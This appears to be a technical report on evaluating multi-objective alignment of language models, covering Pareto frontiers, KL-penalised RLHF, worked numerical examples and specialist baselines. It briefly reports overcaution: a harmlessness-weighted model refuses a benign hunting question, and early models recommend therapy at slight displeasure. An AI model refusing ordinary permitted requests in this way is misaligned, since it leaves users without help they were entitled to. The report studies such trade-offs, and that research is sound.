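# Judging Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models When the Best Possible Trade-Offs Are Unknown

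## What is being compared: several objectives, one model, many trade-offs

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, where improving one can worsen another. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding the responses people prefer. Ordinary RLHF optimizes a single score, so every user gets the same balance of qualities. Multi-objective methods are meant to offer a range of balances, and researchers compare them by plotting the scores each method reaches. Ideally, they would judge these scores against the Pareto frontier, the set of best achievable trade-offs, but nobody can compute it for a large language model. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, mainly models trained on a single quality.

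### A question about hunting

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked one model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and called hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences, equipment and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

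The *objectives*, or qualities that developers want the model to have, are helpfulness and harmlessness. The pair goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues collected separate human judgments for each objective. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse reply. Scoring models trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues also saw how easily a model can become harmless. Replying "I can't answer that" to hostile prompts is probably enough for a very good score, and some of their early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure.

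A model can give partial help instead of fully complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two wordings of the same technical question about igniting fireworks material at a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give whatever help its safety policy allows, withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that holds the task roughly fixed while varying the user's intent, likewise treats a choice between refusing and complying as too coarse for such prompts. An evaluation needs numerical scores to register these intermediate answers.

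### From human choices to a number

A *reward model* is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers fit it to human comparisons so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a person would choose. In the form that Bai and colleagues used, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

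where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only gaps count: adding five to every score would leave each prediction unchanged, so a helpfulness score of 1.3 means nothing in isolation.

The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for how well the response meets the objective. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from the reward users have in mind, which developers usually cannot specify at training time. The two can differ widely. Lee and colleagues score humour with a classifier that separates humorous from humourless text, which they say favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones. A method that does well on their humour axis has learned to write brief, casual replies, whether or not readers find them funny.

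A language model in training is a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: for each prompt $x$, a probability for every possible response $y$. Training raises the probability of responses with high proxy reward. Left unchecked, it can also drift towards odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers charge the policy for moving away from the *starting model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before alignment training. Training on a single reward then means finding the policy that maximizes

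$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

with both averages running over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price per nat.

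Suppose the hunting question has only two possible responses, a list and a refusal. The starting model refuses 10% of the time, and the trained policy refuses 90% of the time. The KL divergence on that prompt is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76 nats. At $\beta = 0.2$, the value Lee and colleagues use, the resulting penalty is 0.35 units of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

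Published values of $\beta$ vary a lot. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01. These values are not directly comparable because the reward scales differ. Within a single experiment, though, a method with a smaller $\beta$ can move further from the starting model and may collect more reward for that reason alone.

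### Dominance and the frontier

To compare whole policies, an evaluator averages. The *expected reward* of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_i(x, y)\big]$$

$J_i$ is the policy's mean score on objective $i$ over its responses to prompts drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for example, uses 2,000 test prompts to estimate it. Some papers, including *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), subtract the KL penalty inside $J_i$, but here $J_i$ is the reward alone.

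With two objectives every policy becomes a point on a plane. Policy $\pi$ *dominates* policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi') \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad J_k(\pi) > J_k(\pi') \text{ for some } k$$

Suppose three policies have harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (0.9, 0.8), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.4). The first policy dominates the second, so anyone who wants more of both qualities has no reason to keep the second. Neither the first nor the third dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each quality matters.

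The *frontier* is what remains after removing every dominated policy from the set $\Pi$ of all policies that could be built:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, J(\pi) : \pi \in \Pi \text{ and no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ dominates } \pi \,\}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the list of expected rewards. On the frontier, a gain in helpfulness has to cost some harmlessness. Inside it, there is slack, and a better method could improve one quality or both for free. The definition depends on $\Pi$, so a larger model or a looser limit on drift can have a different frontier.

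### Weights and the weighted sum

*Preference weights* express the view about what matters. They are non-negative numbers $w_1, \dots, w_M$, one for each of the $M$ objectives, that sum to one. *Linear scalarization* uses them to turn several rewards into a single reward that ordinary RLHF can optimize:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i J_i(\pi)$$

usually with the KL penalty subtracted as before. Weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness make one unit of harmlessness worth four of helpfulness. That exchange rate is only as meaningful as the units, which is why Gupta and colleagues first scale each reward to run roughly from 0 to 1.

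If every weight is positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum lies on the frontier, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives up some reward to stay near the starting model, so it may not lie on the frontier for reward alone. A policy may also miss the frontier if a weight is zero. For example, if helpfulness has zero weight, a bare refusal and a refusal with a useful explanation can score the same, so training doesn't favor the more helpful one.

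The converse also fails, since some frontier points may not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose only three policies existed, with scores (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4). Neither of the other two dominates (4, 4), yet its weighted sum is 4 at any weights, while the better of the other two always reaches at least 5. A developer could toss a coin for each prompt to choose between the two extreme policies, which would average (5, 5) and dominate (4, 4). When $\Pi$ includes all such mixtures, every frontier point maximizes some weighted sum. Lee and colleagues call the assumption that $\Pi$ includes them an idealization for any single trained network, which seems right.

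Developers also combine rewards in ways other than a weighted sum. Panacea can train on the weighted Tchebycheff function, which targets the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one response is fully compliant but dangerous, with helpfulness 1 and safety 0, and another is a partial answer with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the dangerous response scores slightly higher on the weighted sum, 0.70 to 0.69, but its product is 0, compared with 0.54 for the partial answer. Most of the research literature nonetheless uses the weighted sum, as do most of the methods that evaluators have to judge.

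### The methods under evaluation

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a separate policy for each set of preference weights, using the weighted sum of the rewards. Because each trade-off gets its own optimization, Lee and colleagues treat these models as an "oracle". Training them takes so much computation that *Meta-Aligner* leaves out some MORLHF results.

Rewarded Soups, a merging method from Rame and colleagues, trains one specialist model per objective from a shared starting model and averages the specialists' parameters in proportion to the preference weights. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting model tend to stay close enough for their average to function. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains each model on a mix of rewards weighted towards one objective, then calculates the merging proportions that suit the user's weights.

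**One conditioned model.** Here a single model receives the desired balance as an input, and the methods differ in how it gets in:

- Rewards-in-Context, from Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, labels training prompts with the scores their responses earned. The model learns to match the labels, and at use the operator writes in the scores that fit the user's weights.
- Panacea inserts the weights into its low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model.
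- MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, states the weights in the prompt, samples two responses, and trains the model towards the one with the higher weighted sum.
- MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues, also uses the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). It shifts training towards the weights that the current model serves worst.

A further group, which *Merge and Guide* (2025) classes as post-processing, leaves the trained models alone and blends their next-token predictions as they write.

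Lee and colleagues measured training costs for most of these methods on one task, harmlessness against helpfulness at eleven settings of the weights:

| Method | Policies trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

Many researchers try to avoid MORLHF because of the resources it requires. For the same reason, published comparisons often lack a dense set of per-preference models, which would be a useful reference for judging other methods.

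### The evaluator's question

A typical evaluation runs each method at a series of weights, often the eleven from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and plots the average rewards. The undominated points form that method's *front*. Authors use "Pareto front" and "Pareto frontier" for both this measured set and the true one, though Yang and colleagues write "empirical front". In this report, the frontier is the true set of best achievable trade-offs, and a front is what an experiment measured. Apart from sampling error, a front built from policies in $\Pi$ can reach the frontier but not exceed it.

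If method A's front lies outside method B's, so that A has a point dominating each of B's, A is better than B on those rewards and prompts. Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO beat all but one of its rivals in this way. The exception, which merged specialist models trained with the same kind of algorithm, reached the highest score on each individual objective but offered worse trade-offs between them. Which of the two is better therefore depends partly on which part of the front a user cares about.

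Such a ranking, or a plot of the two scores, doesn't show how far A is from the best possible trade-offs. Suppose A scores (0.9, 0.8) and B scores (0.7, 0.6). The frontier might pass through (0.92, 0.82), in which case A is nearly optimal, or through (2.0, 1.9), in which case A's lead over B is small compared with A's distance from the frontier.

A small example from Xie and colleagues has the missing piece. Their "model" has just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

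$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists are at the peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal weights, Rewarded Soups averages them to (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. Bone Soups merges two models trained on 40/60 and 60/40 mixtures, which gives a point near (2, −0.58) with a reward of about −2.60. The true optimum, found by calculus, is (2, −0.6), with a reward of −2.6. Bone Soups therefore beats Rewarded Soups by 0.9 and has almost no room left to improve. An evaluator of language models can measure the 0.9 difference, but would need to know the optimum to see how little room is left.

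## Why the true frontier cannot be computed for a language model

Calculus was enough to find the optimum in the two-parameter example because two short formulas described the whole problem. An alignment problem with only a few possible responses is just as easy to solve, and solving one shows which steps fail for a real model.

### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a prompt allows only a full answer, a refusal and a careful partial answer:

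| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C, partial answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

The starting model averages 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.52 on each objective.

For given preference weights, let $r_w(y)$ be the weighted sum of a response's rewards. The policy that maximizes average $r_w$ minus the KL penalty is

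$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_w(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_w(y)/\beta}$$

This operation is *exponential tilting*. It multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalizing sum $Z$ so that the results add up to one. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for $r_w$ and substitute the result into the penalized score of any policy $\pi$:

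$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_w] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\beta \log Z$ is the best possible penalized score, and any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same equality for tasks with many steps. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) treat the case where developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The optimum is again unique and has the same form, with $\beta$ chosen so that the policy's KL divergence equals the cap.

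Now put all the weight on helpfulness and set $\beta = 0.5$:

| Response | $r_w/\beta$ | Exponential | Times starting probability | Divided by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 3.325 | 0.795 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.108 |
| C | 1.4 | 4.055 | 0.406 | 0.097 |
| Sum | | | $Z$ = 4.181 | 1 |

Helpfulness averages 0.795 + 0.7 × 0.097 = 0.863, and harmlessness averages 0.108 + 0.7 × 0.097 = 0.176. The KL divergence is 0.795 ln(0.795/0.45) + 0.108 ln(0.108/0.45) + 0.097 ln(0.097/0.10), which is 0.296 nats.

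With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. At the same $\beta$, the products in the fourth column become 1.223, 1.223 and 0.406, $Z$ is 2.852, and the probabilities are 0.429, 0.429 and 0.142. Each objective averages 0.528, barely above the starting model. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.009 nats, because C's advantage of 0.2 is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further at this $\beta$.

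So two policies trained with the same $\beta$ can differ more than thirtyfold in how far they drift. To compare them at equal drift, let the balanced policy also move 0.296 nats. Equal weights keep A and B equally likely, so only C's probability $c$ matters, and tilting sets it through

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{0.10}{0.90}\, e^{0.2/\beta}$$

Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.114 gives $c$ = 0.391 and a KL divergence of 0.391 ln(0.391/0.10) + 0.609 ln(0.609/0.90) = 0.296. Each objective then averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.391 = 0.578. The same procedure works at other weights:

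| Weights (helpful, harmless) | $\beta$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.176 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.859 | 0.196 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.129 | 0.789 | 0.325 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

These points and their mirror images lie on the exact frontier for policies that may drift up to 0.296 nats. A larger allowance moves the frontier outwards. With an allowance of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, a policy could give the partial answer every time and score (0.7, 0.7).

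The two single-objective policies give little information about the middle of this frontier. Both leave C at about 10%, so choosing between them with equal probability gives (0.519, 0.519), slightly worse than the starting model.

### The sum runs over every possible text

In the example, $Z$ has three terms. For a language model, it has one for every string of tokens the model could write. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a widely used open model, has 128,256 tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) allows 2,048 tokens for the solution to a mathematics problem, on top of 12,288 for reasoning. There are about $10^{10{,}461}$ strings of exactly 2,048 tokens from that vocabulary. Much simpler questions require the same kind of sum. In an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), finding the exact probability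 that a text ends in the word "love" means adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way.

Some sums of this size can be simplified. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) considers a starting model in which each token depends only on the previous one, and a reward that adds up scores for neighbouring pairs of tokens. The sum then reduces to repeated multiplication by a single matrix. For the vocabulary and length above, that takes roughly $3 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications, which is feasible on one machine. But this shortcut doesn't work for real language models, because they condition on everything written so far and reward models score the finished response as a whole.

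Sampling looks like a way round this. An evaluator estimates average reward from a few thousand responses without listing the rest, and $Z$ is an average too: the mean of $e^{r_w/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate how well sampling works here. If the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ samples give $\beta \log Z$ with a standard error of about

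$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a target error of 0.05, about 5,400 samples per prompt are enough at $\beta = 0.5$. About a trillion are needed at $\beta = 0.2$, and more than $10^{40}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, which Matrenok and colleagues call entirely intractable. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to responses about ten standard deviations above average, which the starting model almost never writes.

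The normal curve probably overstates the difficulty for some reward models, since real scores may not extend that far. If rewards stay between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponential never exceeds about 22,000, and sampling is feasible. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value Gupta and colleagues used with rewards scaled roughly to that range, it can reach $e^{100}$. The difficulty depends on the spread of rewards relative to $\beta$, and when that spread is small enough, an evaluator can calculate useful ceilings from the starting model alone.

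Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by replacing each reward score with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, $Z$ is then $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ on every prompt, or about 2,203 at $\beta = 0.1$. This value is exact, but it applies to a different objective, which depends on how responses rank and ignores how far apart their scores are. With several objectives, it also gives only a ceiling on one combined score, while a frontier requires separate values for helpfulness and harmlessness.

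### The network may be unable to represent the optimum

Knowing $Z$ would give the maximum value but not a model that reaches it. A language model generates text one token at a time, while tilting applies to whole texts, so the correct probabilities for even the first token depend on the reward of every possible continuation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise notes that next-token probabilities can be easy to compute even when exact conditioning on a property of the whole text is hard.

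*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with documents that give a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can produce them easily by picking the primes and multiplying, but a next-token model has to write the product first and then factor it. If no efficient algorithm can factor such numbers, the model's distribution is almost completely different from the target once the primes are long enough.

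*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives a result closer to alignment. Assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have easily checked solutions that are hard to find, there is an efficient language model and an efficient pass/fail filter such that no efficient next-token model produces exactly the texts that pass. A filter is stricter than a KL penalty, which makes bad responses rarer but never removes them. With a small enough $\beta$, however, tilting also puts almost all the probability on passing texts, so the KL-penalized problem can probably be just as hard. Both results show that hard targets exist, but not that helpfulness and harmlessness rewards produce one, and the loss from this source in ordinary alignment could be small.

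Researchers who train one network on several tasks encountered a more ordinary problem, limited capacity, before researchers in language-model alignment did. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses simple linear networks. If the shared layer is wide enough, one network can be best at every task at once, and the frontier is a single point. If the layer has fewer units than there are tasks, improving one task can worsen another, and the achievable scores form several intersecting surfaces. Weighted sums may then miss part of the frontier, as they missed the point (4, 4) earlier, because a single network may be unable to reproduce a mixture of two others.

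In the three-response example, an evaluator who checked only the single-objective scores would miss such a limit. A network might be able to move probability between the full answer and the refusal but not change the partial answer's 10%. Trained on helpfulness alone, with a drift of 0.296 nats, it would score 0.863, the same as the true optimum to three decimals. Trained on equal weights, it would reach only 0.52, while the frontier is at 0.578.

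### Training stops short of the peak

The penalized objective has a single peak as a function of the policy. But training adjusts a network's parameters, and the objective is not concave in those, so a run can settle on a poor policy. A run also learns only from the responses it samples. Response C starts with a probability of 10%, so any run will sample it often. If the best compromise between two real objectives started at one in a billion, a run that draws a few responses per prompt would probably never sample it or reinforce it.

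Even an apparent plateau is weak evidence of a maximum. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours training models to solve mathematics problems, a single-objective task. They fitted a curve to the pass rate $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ describe how quickly it gets there. The ceiling differed between training recipes. In one case, the software that generated responses and the software that updated the model computed slightly different token probabilities. Doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision reduced this mismatch, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with no change to the reward or the model's size. Taking 0.52 as the best possible pass rate for that model would therefore have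 been a substantial underestimate, even if the curve had become completely flat.

They also found that a method that leads at small compute budgets can fall behind at large ones. They began most of their fits only after about 1,500 GPU hours, because including the earliest stage made the fits less stable. The eleven per-preference models of Lee and colleagues took about nine GPU hours each. The tasks and hardware differ too much to compare these hours directly, but published multi-objective comparisons seldom show that their runs had levelled off, let alone at what level of performance.

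Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove that a policy within the KL cap that nearly matches the optimal reward must also be close to the optimal policy as a distribution. So if two runs with the same cap end in very different distributions, at least one has missed the optimum. Similar distributions are much weaker evidence of success, since both runs may have stopped at the same suboptimal policy.

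### Preference weights form a continuum

Computing a frontier requires a solution for every set of weights. Rame and colleagues point out that a small change in preferences can change the solution a lot, so training a separate model for each preference requires closely spaced weights. On the three-response frontier, for example, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the helpfulness score by 0.211, while moving it from 0.6 to 1 adds only another 0.074. Evaluators who use steps of 0.1 need 11 models for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

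If each run reached its optimum, the gaps would be tolerable. An exact optimum at given weights limits how well any policy with the same drift can score at those weights. In the example, the limits from weights 0.5 and 0.6, together with mixtures of the two policies, locate the frontier between them to within about 0.03. Real runs fall short of their optima by unknown amounts, so their scores don't set such limits, and using more closely spaced weights only adds more points of unknown quality.

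Even a complete frontier would describe only the proxy rewards, which may differ from how a reader values the answers. For example, a reader who valued the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4) would find the balanced policy worse than the starting model.

### A frontier belongs to a training procedure

Rame and colleagues conclude that the true frontier is unknown for real applications, because a better starting model, algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could always improve the results. Researchers therefore have to define the frontier relative to a training procedure. The set $\Pi$ in the definition then contains only the policies that fine-tuning under one shared procedure can reach, rather than every policy that could be built.

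Their experiments follow this definition, comparing Rewarded Soups with per-preference training while keeping everything else the same. They scored each front by the area separating it from an optimal point, so smaller is better. Per-preference training did slightly better on news summaries (0.340 versus 0.367), and Rewarded Soups did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186). This is good evidence that, for these tasks and this procedure, merging two specialists performs about as well as training many models. Both fronts could still be far below what a better procedure would reach.

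Changing the starting model can move the frontier even when the rewards and the optimizer stay the same. If the partial answer in the three-response example starts at 30% instead of 10%, with the other two at 35% each, the best balanced policy at 0.296 nats scores 0.635 on each objective, up from 0.578. Results for real models also depend on the starting model. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained five starting models with its method, MOPO, which maximizes one objective while holding the others above a minimum. On normalized helpfulness and harmlessness, MOPO scored (0.29, 0.26) from phi-1.5, a small model, and (0.53, 0.51) from the larger Zephyr-7b-beta. On phi-1.5, switching from Rewards-in-Context to MOPO added about 0.05 to each score, roughly a fifth of the gain from switching the starting model to Zephyr-7b-beta.

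The trade-offs a method can reach also depend on whether the KL penalty keeps the starting model as its reference. Some methods periodically replace it with a recent version of the policy, which lets the policy drift further. Matrenok and colleagues show that $N$ exact rounds of such training with coefficient $\beta$ end at the policy that a single round with $\beta/N$ would give. In the three-response example with equal weights, four rounds at 0.5 reach (0.571, 0.571), while one round reaches (0.528, 0.528). MOPO refreshes its reference in this way, so its $\beta$ isn't comparable to that of a method with a fixed reference. An evaluator measuring how close a method comes to the frontier has to specify at least the starting model, the reward models, the data, the drift allowed and the amount of training, because changing any of them can change the result.

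### Tests on problems with a known frontier

Researchers can also test a method on artificial problems whose frontier they know. Agnihotri and colleagues did this in two ways before turning to language models.

The smaller test has three possible actions and a policy made of three numbers. In one version, the first action beats the second on both objectives, the second beats the third on both, and MOPO learns to choose the first. In another, two actions are undominated, and MOPO gives them equal probability. A third version contains no data on one action, and MOPO avoids that action more as the KL penalty weakens. These are useful checks on the derivation and the code, because a method that failed them could not be trusted at any scale.

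For the larger test, both the input $x$ and the output $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. One pair of rewards is

$$r_1 = e^x + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2$$

For any input, $r_1$ peaks at $y = 1/4$ and $r_2$ at $y = 0$, so the best trade-offs are the outputs between 0 and 1/4. Agnihotri and colleagues used DPO, which learns directly from pairwise preferences, to train policies on three kinds of data: labels from one reward, only the pairs that both rewards ranked the same way, and labels from a weighted sum of the rewards. All of these policies missed large parts of the frontier, while MOPO came close to it. They take this as evidence against combining several objectives into one score.

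The evidence is weaker than it looks. With the rewards above, any fixed weighted sum has a single best output, and as the weights vary, that output runs through the whole range from 0 to 1/4. Exact optimization over a sweep of weights would therefore recover the entire frontier, so the failure comes from training at too few weights or from imperfect training. The second pair of rewards is

$$r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

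Here weighted sums do miss the middle of the frontier, but the middle is optimal only among policies that always give the same output for a given input. At $x = 0$, the output $y = 0.5$ scores (0.25, −0.41). Choosing $y = 0$ or $y = 1$ with equal probability averages (0.50, −0.35), which is better on both objectives. Language models sample their responses and evaluators average the scores, so the random policy is the fairer comparison. Even in this example, the "known" frontier depends on which policies are allowed.

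Small problems are better at refuting general claims. Agnihotri and colleagues use a tiny network with three outputs to disprove the claim that merging specialists always yields the optimal policy. Each specialist favours one output. Averaging their parameters in proportions $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ gives the outputs raw scores of $\lambda_1^2, \lambda_2^2, \lambda_3^2$. At weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal policy needs raw scores that differ from one another by the same amounts as the weights do, and no proportions that add up to one can produce them. But merging falls only slightly short in this example. Merging in proportion to the weights gives a penalized score about 0.005 below the optimum of 0.370, while the starting model scores 0.333.

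Success on small problems carries over less well, because they leave out the difficulties of language models. With three actions, the normalizing constant $Z$ is a sum of three terms, the policy can represent any distribution, and training can run until it converges. For language models, Agnihotri and colleagues call $Z$ intractable, fit the policy by an approximate method, and compare only "empirical" fronts. MOPO usually leads on these fronts, but the toy results couldn't have predicted where it doesn't. Starting from Mistral-7b, a rival method called PARM scored (0.48, 0.47) on helpfulness and harmlessness, against (0.45, 0.47) for MOPO, a difference within the spread between runs.

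## Training single-objective baselines and reading them as upper bounds

Evaluators usually use *single-objective baselines*, or specialists, in place of the frontier. Each specialist is trained on one reward alone. If a model trained only for helpfulness averages a helpfulness score of 1.9, evaluators treat 1.9 as roughly the highest score such a model can reach, and measure how far a multi-objective method falls below it. *APEX* (2026), a method for vision-language generation, makes this assumption explicit by setting a "Utopia Point" for each objective at the "empirical upper bound" that specialists achieved.

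### Checking that the objectives conflict

The comparison is informative only if the objectives conflict. If one model can maximize both rewards, every competent method ends up near the same point, and the evaluation can't distinguish methods that handle trade-offs well from methods that ignore the preference weights.

Lee and colleagues measured conflict on responses from the starting model, before optimizing it for either objective. They scored the responses with both reward models and counted how often the two ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated rewards would agree about half the time. The datasets were HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues), BeaverTails (whose prompts mostly invite harmful answers), and a set of Reddit posts to summarize.

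| Dataset | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit | summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit | summary quality (another reward model), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

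On the last pair, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight setting, so its front shrank to a single point. Even training a separate model for each setting spread the scores only slightly. An evaluator who used only this pair would learn almost nothing about how well a method follows preferences.

The agreement figure is better for ruling out unsuitable reward pairs than for predicting how hard a trade-off will be. The two Reddit pairs have almost the same agreement, but the first still produced a front, though one with many dominated points. The figure also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0.99, 0.99) and (0, 1). The two rewards disagree on the ranking of every pair of responses, yet a model that always gives the second response nearly maximizes both rewards.

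### Training the baselines

The basic rule is to change only the reward, as Rame and colleagues did. *LLMdoctor* (2026) compares its method, which steers a model while it generates text, with helpfulness and harmlessness specialists that share a starting model (Alpaca-7B), a preference dataset, a learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

Training every specialist with the same settings can put some at a disadvantage. When Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, changing the rate moved both methods' fronts inward or outward and changed their length. A rate that suits a helpfulness reward could leave a humour specialist undertrained. It is fairer to give every specialist the same search, say over three learning rates, and keep the best result for each. The evaluator should choose that result on validation prompts and report its scores on separate test prompts,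 because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

"Equal compute" is ambiguous too. At the same number of passes through the data, a specialist uses every update for one reward, while a model that serves all preferences divides its updates among them. A specialist used as an upper bound should get at least as many updates as the whole multi-objective model. Giving each of two specialists half as many would equalize the total but set the upper bounds too low. The comparison by Lee and colleagues roughly meets this standard, since each of their specialists took slightly longer to train than MAESTRO.

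Some specialists barely improve even with adequate compute. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains one model to combine the skills of several specialists, left out a specialist for clear reasoning because training did not meaningfully improve clarity over the starting model. In the same work, a specialist rewarded only for correct final answers was a weaker teacher than specialists whose rewards also graded the reasoning, probably because a right-or-wrong reward gives a model less to learn from. A low specialist score can therefore mean that the reward is hard to learn from, even when the model has plenty of room to improve.

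### Equal penalty or equal drift

A fair comparison also has to control drift from the starting model. Using the same KL coefficient $\beta$ everywhere is simple but may not do this, because models trained with the same $\beta$ can drift very different distances, as the three-response example showed.

One reason is the scale of the rewards. The optimal policy depends on the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every humour score has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for the humour specialist. Another reason is that a weighted sum scales down each reward. With equal weights on two objectives, a helpfulness gain of 1 adds only 0.5 to the training reward, while the KL penalty per nat stays the same.

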